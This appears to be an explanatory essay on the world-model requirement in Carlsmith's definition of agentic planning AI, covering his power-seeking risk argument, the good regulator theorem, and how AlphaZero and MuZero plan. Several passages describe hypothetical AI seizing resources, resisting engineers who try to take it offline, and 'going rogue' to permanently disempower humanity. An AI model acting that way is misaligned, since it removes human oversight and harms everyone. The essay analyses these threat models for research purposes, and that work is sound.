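# The world-model requirement in definitions of agentic planning AI

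## What does the definition of agentic planning ask for?

Agentic planning is a term from the debate over whether advanced AI could permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, uses it for a system that pursues objectives by making plans and carrying them out, and that does so "on the basis of models of the world". A world model is, roughly, whatever lets a system predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. Most of the difficulty with the definition comes from this requirement, because it is far from obvious which AI systems have a world model.

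The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith needed the term for an argument in six steps. First, by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems of a certain dangerous type. Second, people will have strong incentives to build them. Third, it will be much harder to make these systems safe than to make unsafe ones that still look attractive enough to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems will seek power in ways nobody intended, doing more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In April 2021 Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 5% that all six steps would come true. A year later his estimate was above 10%.

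### Why the argument needs a planner with a model

Carlsmith calls the dangerous type an APS system, after three properties. *Advanced capability* means the system beats the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* is the property just defined. *Strategic awareness* means the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power. The capability condition makes any power-seeking by the system worth worrying about, and the other two conditions are meant to explain why it would seek power.

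Carlsmith gives an example of a harmful system that poses no threat to the future. An AI runs an electrical grid, and its designers want it to supply two towns, A and B. Because its objectives are flawed, it sends electricity only to A in certain storms. Town B may suffer badly, but the system doesn't hack into extra computers to find better ways of supplying A, and it doesn't resist when engineers come to take it off the grid.

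Carlsmith expects a system to seek power by default when it plans towards a flawed objective, power would serve that objective, and the models it plans with put it in a position to recognise this. Without such a model, the last condition fails. More computing power might still be good for town A, but nothing inside the system connects the two, so the usefulness of the computers can't affect what it does. The general idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power, because power helps with so many goals, is called instrumental convergence.

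"Can't" is a little too strong. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, commenting on the report in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, pointed out that a chess program will learn to protect its queen without any planning if it plays enough games. Something similar happened with resources when OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying unseen and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to seize the blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock them in place. Carlsmith, who cites the experiment, thinks it is unclear how much planning those agents did.

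A system can pick up power-gathering habits without representing where they lead. Carlsmith accepts this, and in a footnote he sketches a version of his argument that does without planning. Roughly, if a system reliably brings about outcomes of some kind across many complex situations, its behaviour will carry over to a new situation, and power would help bring about those outcomes there, then we should expect it to seek power there. He relies on this version less, and it does look weaker. It depends almost entirely on the behaviour carrying over, which is harder to believe if developers trained the system to produce those outcomes without any visible grabs for power.

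A world model reduces an agent's need for practice. Agents can practice locking a ramp in simulation until they get good at it, but taking over the world is hard to rehearse. Garfinkel compares the case to a Bond villain who has to learn world domination the way people learn to ride a bike. People would notice the villain's early attempts, which he could avoid if he were able to work out the whole scheme in his head beforehand.

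An agent may see that power would help it and still not seize it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would serve many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it, and from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Having a world model doesn't mean an agent will seize power, because an agent that knows very well how to rob a bank may still have excellent reasons not to.

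Carlsmith has moved some way in this direction. In a later essay, from a series on solving the alignment problem, he writes that his earlier work left instrumental convergence too amorphous. He now adds conditions on what the system cares about, how far ahead it cares, and whether "going rogue" beats the best alternative open to it. The new scheme still requires a world model, but for a narrower purpose. The system needs an adequate model to recognise the rogue option and weigh it up.

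### The "close enough" standard

Carlsmith starts from a familiar kind of human thinking, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then doing it. We tend to picture the person as (a) having a model of the world that represents how actions cause outcomes, and (b) using that model to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criteria, which may be quite complicated. These criteria are the person's objectives.

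Separating the two parts helps to diagnose failures. If an AI system loses money on the stock market, it may have been trying to make money but misjudged which way a share would move, or it may have been pursuing something other than profit. Only the second failure is a problem with its objectives, the kind Carlsmith's argument concerns.

Some algorithms literally do (a) and (b). They search over possible sequences of actions and evaluate them, or they start from the desired end and work backwards. Whether humans do this is disputed, and Carlsmith doesn't try to settle it. He claims only that humans do something "close enough" to (a) and (b) to justify predicting their behaviour, at least sometimes, with (a) and (b) in mind. He applies the same standard to machines, and it places no specific constraint on the algorithm or the form of the representation. A simulator with a search procedure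 can meet the standard, and so can a neural network whose weights nobody knows how to read, provided that it supports similar predictions.

Carlsmith doesn't count pulling a hand off a hot stove as planning. It is a reflex, a bare "if-then" in the nervous system. But all complex thinking consists of many simple steps like that one, so finding only if-thens inside a network doesn't show that it doesn't plan.

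This permissiveness leaves the definition imprecise. Carlsmith does not say how close is close enough, or over what range of situations the predictions have to hold. He also builds the predictions that his argument relies on into the definition. In his replies in the Open Philanthropy review, he says that systems which plan with strategic awareness are "by (intentional) definition" in a position to notice reasons for gaining power. This is legitimate as long as readers keep it in mind. But, as Carlsmith himself warns, a reader might grant that some system "plans" in a loose sense and then draw a conclusion that only a stricter sense supports.

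His definition omits many conditions that could otherwise exclude a system. The system needn't contain an explicit objective function, a formula that scores outcomes. It needn't maximise expected utility, which means choosing the option with the highest average value when each outcome is weighted by its probability. It may plan only some of the time. Its objectives can be short-term, messy and different from one circumstance to the next, and it may have none until someone gives it a task. It needn't learn after deployment. It may be able to act only by answering questions, and its plans may concern only how to use its own computing resources. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it is planning.

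The definition also doesn't require any single component to be a planner. Carlsmith imagines automating the long-term strategy of a company's chief executive with several systems. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, a second generates plans that should score well on that prediction, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks. The combined system pursues higher earnings and counts as an agentic planner, even though none of its components pursues that goal.

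### Which systems qualify

The definition of agentic planning is evidently easy to meet. MuZero meets it: this program from the AI company DeepMind learns a model of a game such as chess, Go or an Atari title and uses it to plan its moves. Its predecessors AlphaGo and AlphaZero also qualify, as do various self-driving cars, at least on Carlsmith's understanding in 2021 that they combine map-like route planning with short-term predictions of behaviour on the road. AlphaGo is an agentic planner even though its model covers only the Go board, which leaves it without strategic awareness and unable to make plans that involve power over humans.

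Thermostats, bottle caps, balls rolling downhill and robots that twitch at random do not meet the definition. Neither do forest fires, although a definition of agency based only on results might include them, because a fire keeps spreading under quite varied conditions. A fire fails this definition because nothing in it predicts that spreading uphill will reach more trees. Carlsmith says he likes to emphasise planning for a related reason. People will happily say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep the house at a certain temperature, but hardly anyone would say that it is planning to.

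AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, is harder to classify. It carries out complex, flexible strategies over long stretches of play, as one would expect of a planner. But Carlsmith is unsure how far it does anything close to representing the long-term consequences of its actions and acting in light of them. He is equally undecided about systems like GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, which was trained to predict human text. He says such a system might do something like planning as it produces its output, but we couldn't necessarily tell from the output.

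Carlsmith is firmer about a system that only writes plans down. A GPT-3-like model given the opening words of an excellent business plan may well produce one, but it fails part (b) of the definition because it doesn't produce the plan in order to select outputs that promote its own objectives. Being confined to text doesn't disqualify it, since Carlsmith allows that a system that can only answer questions may qualify. He made the same point when Garfinkel proposed a neater definition of an APS system, as one that can accurately predict which actions would give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith objected that this would include oracle-like systems, which can generate plans without using that ability to pursue anything.

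These verdicts date from before companies began to deploy language models as agents. In the later essay, Carlsmith distinguishes a system's ability to search over plans and execute them from whether planning actually drives its behaviour in a given case. A language model might have the ability while something else produces its output. He also requires that the system be coherent enough to carry out its plan, and that its search include plans for going rogue. He thinks existing AI agents already meet many of these conditions.

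### A fork with two rewards

We can describe what it would take to settle a case like AlphaStar using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. A *state* is the situation the system is in, and an *action* is something it can do there. The system's *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that turns what it has observed into its next action. The environment's *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action taken.

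Picture a system at a fork in a path. Going left reaches a reward of 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise reaches nothing. Going right reaches a reward of 6 for certain. On average, then:

- left is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- right is worth 1 × 6 = 6

A planner and a system that acts from habit will both end up going left, but they store different things. The planner stores the transition probabilities and the size of each reward, and multiplies them when it has to choose. It is *model-based* because it has a separate component that predicts the environment. The habitual system is *model-free*. It has gone both ways many times and stores only a running score for each, 8 for left and 6 for right. The notes *Models and Planning*, which draw on Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 2018 textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, say that model-based methods rely mainly on planning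 and model-free methods mainly on learning.

Then somebody cuts the reward on the left from 10 to 5, and both systems see the change. The planner changes one number, recalculates the value of going left as 0.8 × 5 = 4, and goes right on its next turn. The habit-follower has no separate record of the reward to update. Its score for left is still 8, so it will keep going left until enough trips with the smaller reward have lowered the score below 6. If each trip moves the stored score a tenth of the way towards the reward just received, the score after *n* trips will on average be 4 + 4 × 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 6 at the seventh trip.

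The planner benefits because most of its knowledge is still correct. Going left still leads to the reward four times in five, and only the size of the reward has changed. McGill University's lecture slides *Model-Based RL* (2026) argue for going beyond model-free methods partly because some parts of a problem can change while others stay the same. Psychologists make the same distinction between model-free and model-based methods in humans and animals. *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, by Gershman, Markman and Otto, describes a habitual system that favours actions that have led to reward before, and a goal-directed system that favours actions that cause reward according to an internal model. The paper adds that some evidence suggests the two systems are more intertwined than simple competition would imply.

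Before the cut, both systems went left at the fork every time, so no one watching could have told them apart. AlphaStar poses the same problem. For Carlsmith's "close enough" standard, the prediction that matters is therefore what a system will do when circumstances change in a way its past rewards haven't prepared it for. A first real chance to gain power over people would be such a change.

The engineers' labels don't exactly match Carlsmith's definition, because "model-free" may describe only how a system was trained. In the Open Philanthropy review, Garfinkel treats planning as a process that uses a simulation to improve a policy. Carlsmith answers that he also cares about planning that the policy itself performs. He would still worry about a system that learned purely from real experience if its policy worked out schemes for taking over the world.

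### What the definition leaves open

At the fork, the model is easy to identify because it is a short list of probabilities and rewards that anyone can read. In a neural network, the model may be spread over billions of weights, and then someone has to decide what counts as a model.

To meet the definition, a system must also use its model when choosing what to do. Carlsmith says a language model wouldn't qualify if it had detailed knowledge of how companies and governments work but never drew on it in choosing what to output.

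Part (a) of his gloss also includes causal relationships. Suppose a system has only watched others at the fork, where strong walkers tend to go left and can reach a reward that weak ones can't. The system may predict very well who gets the reward and still be wrong about what would happen if it went left itself.

The world model could also be outside the system that plans. In the chief-executive example, one system makes the predictions and another makes the plans, and a program or a human adviser might supply predictions too.

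Finally, models differ in how much they cover. One may represent a fork in a path, another a Go board, and another the people who can switch the system off. All of these can support agentic planning, but only a model that includes people and their power over the system could give the system strategic awareness.

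## What makes something a model of the world?

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an animal might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions. It could then try out alternatives on the model, where mistakes do little harm, and act on the best one. Such a model needn't look like the thing it represents. One of Craik's examples, in *The Nature of Explanation*, was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys that works like the tides in the respects that matter.

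People now use "model of the world" more broadly than Craik did. A car's satnav contains three examples. The dot on the map records where the car is now. The traffic forecast predicts that the jam ahead will clear by six, whatever this driver does. The route planner predicts when the car will arrive if it takes the motorway or the coast road. Only the route planner's predictions let anyone compare options, which Carlsmith's definition requires because part (a) of his gloss specifies a model of how actions lead to outcomes.

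In symbols, the dot is a state *s*, the traffic forecast is P(*s′* | *s*), and the route planner's predictions are P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which is the transition function. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines a world model as an approximation of the transition function with limited error, and distinguishes it from a representation of the environment's present state, which other researchers also call a world model. Predictions one step ahead are enough to start with, because a planner can feed each predicted state back in to get the next one, although the errors build up.

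### Four awkward machines

It is harder to say when a physical object contains a model of the world. Four machines, three real and one imaginary, pose problems for most answers.

A simple thermostat has a metal strip that bends as the room cools, until it closes a circuit and the heating comes on.

The Watt governor kept early steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball on the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, the arms rise and a linkage closes the steam valve a little. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous among cognitive scientists in 1995 by comparing it with a computer program an engineer might write for the same job. The program would measure the speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and adjust the valve,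 whereas the governor adjusts the valve without those earlier steps. Van Gelder argued that the angle of the arms doesn't even represent the speed, because the arms and the engine continuously change each other. The philosopher William Bechtel replied that it does, because the valve responds to the speed only through the angle.

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Rodney Brooks attacked the symbolic AI of the day. He held that the world is its own best model. As Richens and colleagues describe his view, all intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perceiving and acting, without learning explicit representations. One of his laboratory's robots, Herbert, collected drinks cans from offices at MIT. Once Herbert had lined itself up with a can, its arm started to reach because the wheels had stopped turning, not because it received a signal reporting the can. The hand closed when something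 came between its fingers.

The imaginary machine is a giant lookup table, with a row for every possible history of observations and an action written in each row. In principle, it could act exactly like an excellent planner without working anything out. Nobody will build one, because with 10 possible observations at each step, a table for 100 steps needs about 10¹⁰⁰ rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

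A model could be defined as something whose structure corresponds to the structure of the world. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, had difficulty making this precise. A table-top replica of Chartres cathedral is clearly a model, and so, presumably, are a relief map of Switzerland with the heights exaggerated and a subway map on which only the connections are right. They found that one can keep adding small distortions without ever reaching a natural boundary between models and everything else. The definition also includes the thermostat's strip, because it corresponds to the temperature, as the governor's arms do to the speed, Herbert's wheel sensors to its motion, the rows of the table to histories, and tree rings to past summers.

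A stricter version requires the model to change as the world changes, so that someone could run it forward to predict the future. Kelvin's machine meets this requirement. The strip and the arms fail because they move only when the room or the engine moves them, so they can't be run ahead of it. Herbert and the table fail too, since neither contains anything that steps from one predicted state to the next. But this version goes beyond Carlsmith's definition, which sets no conditions on the form of the representation.

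Philosophers often add that a representation must be able to be wrong. Tree rings fail this test, because people can misread them but the rings themselves can't be wrong about the weather. A thermostat passes, at least once somebody has said what it is for, because a lamp placed under it will make it turn the heating off in a freezing room. A governor with a stiff linkage, a lookup table with a misprint, and the can-collecting robot Herbert when it picks up a vase also pass. These errors are about the present, except perhaps the table's. A planner that stores a probability of 0.8 for reaching a reward by a path that a flood has washed away is wrong about what would happen if it went that way. Nothing in Herbert could be wrong in that sense. A bad row in the table is simply a bad action, and we can't tell from one row alone whether it reflects a false belief or a strange goal.

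We might also require that the system use the model to guide its actions. This would exclude tree rings, as well as a language model that never uses its stored knowledge. It would include all four machines, because the strip, the arms, the sensors and the rows serve only to guide the machines' actions.

Carlsmith's definition requires that predictions about actions meet the last two criteria. Something in the system must represent, correctly or incorrectly, what would follow from each of several actions, and the system must use those predictions to choose among them. The lookup table is harder to classify, but the thermostat, the governor and Herbert fail this test. We can therefore agree with Brooks that a robot may do useful work without a world model and still deny that it plans.

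### The good regulator theorem

Much of this sorting would be unnecessary if anything that controls its surroundings well had to contain a model of them. Conant and Ashby claimed to have proved something like this. They concluded that their theorem made model-making compulsory for designers of regulators, and that a living brain, insofar as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

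Their proof concerns a system, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. Suppose a machine pushes a dial up from zero by 1, 2 or 3 notches and the regulator then pushes it down by some number. Conant and Ashby measure success by how low the regulator keeps the entropy of the outcome, −Σ p(*z*) log p(*z*), where p(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. Entropy is high when the outcomes are spread out and zero when the outcome is always the same. A regulator that pushes the dial down as far as the machine pushed it up returns it to zero every time, so it is optimal.

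Suppose that a regulator sometimes met the same push with different responses, and that these left the dial in different places. It could then make the outcomes more lopsided, and so lower their entropy, by giving one of those responses more often. An optimal regulator's responses to a given push must therefore all leave the dial in the same place, so it can use just one of them with the same result. This gives a rule that assigns one response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call this rule a mapping from the system to the regulator, and they say that the regulator is in this sense a model of the system.

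That is a very weak sense of "model". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says that the paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has ever seen on a piece of mathematics. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the state of the system perfectly, and it counts a regulator that only copies its input to its output, as the one at the dial does, as a model. Richens and colleagues point out that the regulator's rule could even be constant. If our regulator can bolt the dial in place, bolting it is an optimal response to every push, and that response carries no information about the pushes. On their reading, the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises entropy has a deterministic policy, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same state.

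Even this may overstate what the good regulator theorem shows. Conant and Ashby allow that equally successful regulators may not be models, and say only that those are unnecessarily complex. A commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* objects that the paper starts with regulators that bring about good outcomes and then switches to measuring entropy. A heating system that holds a bedroom at exactly 45 °C counts as perfect by that measure.

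The paper makes a distinction that helps with the awkward machines. Thermostats and governors are *error-controlled*, meaning they respond only after something has started to go wrong. A cow has a reflex of this kind that generates more heat when its blood cools. But if you blow ice-cold air past a cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby consider this kind of regulation more advanced, and it looks more like foresight. However, a fixed link from cold skin to more heat would be enough to produce it, without the cow comparing any options.

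Wentworth also works out when a regulator would have to build a model. For example, a scout might survey a valley in the morning, have only a small notebook for recording it, and learn at noon which of many possible missions to carry out. If the missions are varied enough that any difference in what the scout knows could matter for one of them, the notes have to preserve all of that knowledge. If space is also scarce, they should preserve nothing else. Wentworth proves that the smallest notes that still allow the best decision on every mission are equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the state of the valley, given what the scout saw. These notes are a model in a serious sense, but in this example they describe only the current state of the valley, like the satnav's dot with error bars, so the scout still needs to know what each action would do.

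Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, but it relies on an observer to interpret the regulator's internal states. They define a good regulator as any machine that, from a suitable start, keeps itself and its surroundings in acceptable conditions indefinitely. The observer assigns each internal state of the machine a "belief", the set of conditions the surroundings might be in while the machine is in that state. Under the theorem, these beliefs always change consistently, as they would for a reasoner who knew how the environment worked and was free to forget things.

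A small example shows how little this can amount to. A thermostat has the job of keeping a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. The room gains a degree a minute with the heating on and loses a degree a minute with it off, and the thermostat switches the heating off at 24 and on at 20. Then the beliefs are:

- heating on: the room is at 20, 21, 22 or 23
- heating off: the room is at 21, 22, 23 or 24

Virgo and colleagues also discuss a doorstop, whose model is even simpler than the thermostat's. It has only one state, so it has one belief, which never changes. They call such a model trivial and contrast it with the model an observer would attribute to a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They don't offer a measure of how trivial a model is, though they say much more remains to be worked out. Because the theorem is true of all good regulators, it can't be used to identify which of them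 plan.

### Can we fit a model to anything?

Decision theorists have a better-known way of inferring beliefs from behaviour. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's preferences among uncertain prospects satisfy certain consistency rules, that person acts as if they assigned probabilities to events and utilities to outcomes, and always chose the option with the highest expected utility. Such results are called representation theorems. One could treat these probabilities as the agent's world model, though the theorem shows only that the agent acts as if it had them.

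Richens and colleagues explain why this doesn't work. We may be able to assign a world model and a utility function to an agent that picks its actions at random, yet acting at random requires no learning about the world. For example, we could say that a robot moving at random at the fork with two rewards doesn't care which reward it gets, or whether it gets one. Choosing at random is then as good as any other policy, and any beliefs about the two paths fit the robot's behaviour. Savage requires more than this, including a ranking of all the available acts, and Richens and colleagues note that most current AI systems don't satisfy his assumptions. The theorem is about how an observer can describe an agent, not about whether the agent has learned how its environment works.

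Carlsmith's "close enough" standard seems to have the same problem. Carlsmith means it to exclude thermostats and twitching robots, but it is hard to see how it does if an observer can fit a model and a goal even to them.

I think the best reply is that describing behaviour after the fact is much easier than predicting it, and Carlsmith asks for prediction.

The fitted story correctly predicts that the indifferent robot will keep twitching. But the beliefs in that story add nothing to the prediction, because we could replace them with completely different ones and predict exactly the same behaviour. If we give the robot real preferences instead, the story wrongly predicts that it will favour the right-hand path once somebody cuts the reward on the left.

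Describing the thermostat as having beliefs predicts its behavior correctly, but so does the shorter rule "off at 24, on at 20". But if you know that a chess program understands the rules and is trying to win, you can predict that it will checkmate in one move when it can, even in a position no one has played before. You couldn't predict that from a short list of habits. Virgo and colleagues make a related point, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that an observer chooses whether to describe a system in terms of beliefs, but the patterns that make the description possible are really in the system.

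This reply makes the standard a matter of degree. How much a model-based description helps depends on which situations we want to predict and what other descriptions we have. Someone who could calculate the firing of every neuron in a person's brain might be able to predict what that person will do without mentioning beliefs. This isn't a problem for Carlsmith's argument, because it is about what people should expect AI systems to do, and people can't do that kind of calculation.

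It also settles the case of the lookup table. A complete table responds as a planner would in every situation, so Carlsmith has to count it as a planner, and he accepts that any remaining difference doesn't affect prediction. This seems right if the worry is about losing control, since being outmanoeuvred by a table is no better than being outmanoeuvred by a search algorithm. A table with sensible entries only for ordinary situations is just a large set of habits, and we would have no reason to expect it to act like a planner when it first had a real chance to gain power. Richens and colleagues have a stronger answer to the Savage problem. They prove that the behaviour of a sufficiently competent agent reveals the true dynamics of its environment, whatever the agent's architecture.

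### What researchers mean by "world model" in 2026

Engineers who build world models don't agree on a definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines a world model broadly as a learned representation of aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. Under this definition, a representation of only the environment's current state can count, and so can a system trained only on videos to predict the next frame.

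In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition, in which a world model predicts both how an environment evolves and how that depends on the agent's actions. They report that researchers in model-based reinforcement learning often use the term to mean a learned transition function together with a predictor of rewards, while others mean a general-purpose simulator that can support reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

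*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the ambition to build internal models back to Craik, among others, and sorts world models by what they can do. A *Predictor* predicts one step ahead. A *Simulator* chains these predictions into longer sequences that stay coherent, respond sensibly to a change of action, and obey the laws of the domain, such as physics or the rules of a computer program. An *Evolver* also revises its own model when evidence contradicts it. Carlsmith's definition doesn't require an Evolver, because it doesn't require learning after deployment. A Predictor that takes actions into account could be enough to plan a single move. Strategic awareness probably needs something closer to a Simulator, since gaining and keeping power usually takes many steps.

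For people who work on language-model agents, a world model may be more like a set of working notes. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) define it as the information an agent maintains about its task, environment, tools and self, including any record it can use to choose, check or revise its later actions. They list seven components: knowledge of the domain, the effects of tools, the dynamics of the environment, the agent's own abilities, other agents, the task, and cause and effect. They write that in current agents these components are usually scattered across prompts, network weights, databases, tools and controlling software, and that the causal component is largely absent.

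The definitions also disagree about whether a world model includes goals. Chu and colleagues keep rewards and the policy outside it, so a weather simulator can be a world model without a planner. Zidan and colleagues include reward prediction, and Upreti and colleagues include a representation of what the user really wants. Carlsmith needs the separation that Chu and colleagues make, because without it he couldn't distinguish a trading system that misjudged a share from one that wasn't trying to make a profit.

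## Does a learned, abstract model count as much as a simulator?

AlphaZero's model is clearly separate from its goal. DeepMind's programmers gave it the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi as code that takes a position and a move and returns the exact next position, regardless of who is winning. MuZero has to learn where its moves lead, and what it learns looks nothing like a board. Dreamer, a family of agents that play video games, also learns a model, but uses it mainly to practise before acting. All three can predict the consequences of actions, but they differ in what they predict and when those predictions influence a choice.

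### AlphaZero searches with exact rules

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, combine the rules with a neural network. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, which serves as a hint about where to look, and a value, which estimates how the game will end. To choose a move, AlphaZero repeats a short procedure:

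1. Starting from the current position, it follows promising moves, using the rules to work out each new position, until it reaches one it hasn't examined.
2. The network estimates the value of that position and suggests moves from there.
3. The program adds this value to the running average of every move along the way.

After, say, 800 repetitions, it plays the move it has tried most often. This method, called Monte Carlo tree search, is a form of decision-time planning, in which a system predicts and compares the consequences of possible actions when it has to choose one.

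AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the moves ranked highest by the search, and its position evaluations towards the actual game results. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish, a champion chess program, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

AlphaZero's model is exact only about the board. The rules determine which moves are legal, which position follows each move and when the game is over, but not how the opponent will reply. The search predicts replies by simulating self-play, which in effect models the opponent as a player like AlphaZero. So even AlphaZero relies on a learned network to predict another player's moves.

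### MuZero searches without a board

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with three learned functions:

- The *representation function* turns what the program has observed into a list of numbers, called a hidden state.
- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
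- The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

The search is much the same as before. When MuZero considers a knight move in chess, the first function turns the position into numbers, the second turns those numbers and the move into new numbers, and the third uses the new numbers to estimate how good the move is. MuZero never produces a picture of the board after the move.

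Nothing in its training asks for one. Training takes a stretch of real play, applies the dynamics function five times using the moves actually played, and compares the predictions with what the play and the search produced. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, the quantity to minimise is

Σ (reward error + value error + policy error), summed over steps *k* = 0 to 5.

MuZero's training loss has no term that penalizes the hidden state for misrepresenting the position. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it". MuZero checks which moves are legal only in the actual current position. Deeper in the search, it relies on the network having learned not to suggest moves that never occur in training, and it can search past the end of a game.

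MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with less computation per position. It was trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, but when tested in Go with up to ten seconds per move, it still did as well as a search that used the exact rules of the game. It also beat the best earlier model-free system in 42 of 57 Atari games.

MuZero's mechanism supports Carlsmith's verdict that it is an agentic planner. Its dynamics function makes a separate prediction for each action, and its search uses these predictions to choose an action.

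### A model of the world or of the task?

One could still object that MuZero has a model of its task and not of the world. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the theory behind models of this kind. It rests on the *Bellman update*, a standard way to calculate how good a state is from the states that may follow it:

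T_π v(*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *A*) + γ*v*(*S′*)]

Here *A* is an action chosen by the policy π, *S′* is the next state according to the model, *r* is the immediate reward, *v* assigns a value to each state, and γ discounts later rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same updates for every combination of policy and value function from those sets.

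The fork with two rewards shows how wrong such a model can be. Going left offers a 0.8 chance of reaching a place worth 10, or 8 on average. Suppose a model instead predicts that going left always leads to a bench, and the value function assigns the bench a value of 8. Ignoring discounting, this model and an accurate one both produce an update of 8 for going left.

A planner that uses the bench model will make the right choice even though there is no bench. MuZero would probably have to represent the fork in roughly this way, because its dynamics function gives only one next state for each action and can't represent chance directly, though later versions can.

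If we add a second value function, in which the place on the left is worth 5 and the bench is still worth 8, the true update becomes 0.8 × 5 = 4. The bench model still gives 8, so the two models are no longer value equivalent. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. If we include every policy and function, only a perfect model is left, or none if the system can't represent a perfect one.

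The set of models that fit may shrink slowly as value functions are added. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, a full transition function contains 99 × 100 × 4 = 39,600 independent numbers. Grimm and colleagues prove that, when the rewards are known, at most |*S*|(|*S*||*A*| − *mk*) numbers stay free, where |*S*| is the number of states, |*A*| the number of actions, *m* the number of independent policies and *k* the number of independent value functions. With 4 policies and 10 functions the bound is 36,000, so a model that is correct for all of them may fix less than a tenth of the transition function. With 4 policies and 100 functions, the bound is zero.

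This freedom is useful to engineers because a network has limited capacity, and a robot crossing a park shouldn't use that capacity to predict every leaf. Grimm and colleagues show that a model fitted to predict transitions as well as possible can fail to be value equivalent, even when the same network could have represented a value-equivalent model. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), considers models that correctly predict the long-run value of each policy. A model that does this for every deterministic policy is sufficient for optimal planning and can ignore anything that never affects reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this kind of modelling "task-relevant misspecification".

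We can test whether a model is about the world or the task by changing the task. An agent can reuse a model of the world for a new goal, as Oh points out in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026). Suppose the rules of chess changed so that the player who gets checkmated wins. AlphaZero's network would need retraining, but its code for moving the pieces would still be correct, and a search deep enough to reach the end of the game could use the new goal immediately. MuZero's dynamics function might have discarded information that matters only for the new goal. By this test, MuZero's model is much closer to a model of the task.

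Leaving out whatever doesn't affect reward makes less difference to Carlsmith's argument than it might seem to, because in some tasks much of the world affects reward. If people can switch a system off and so end its rewards, a model that correctly values every policy has to distinguish policies that leave people able to do this from policies that don't. It can still ignore irrelevant details, such as the colour of their coats. A system that plays Go can ignore the world outside the game, but for one that runs a company, customers, rivals and regulators all affect reward.

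### Plans the model has not seen

All this assumes that the model is value equivalent for the policies the planner considers. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption for MuZero. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total reward the sequence actually produced.

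Over one or a few steps, the predictions were nearly perfect for the agent's own behaviour. They were worse for longer sequences, even though He and colleagues tested no more than the five or ten steps used in training, and for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. A planner using such a model can search for a long time without finding the better policy, because the model misjudges how good that policy is.

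He and colleagues then removed the policy prior, which suggests moves to try, so the search treated all actions alike. They also replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model, so the search depended more on the model. This search performed well with the true rules, but with MuZero's learned model it did much worse on the pole and failed completely on the spacecraft and Breakout.

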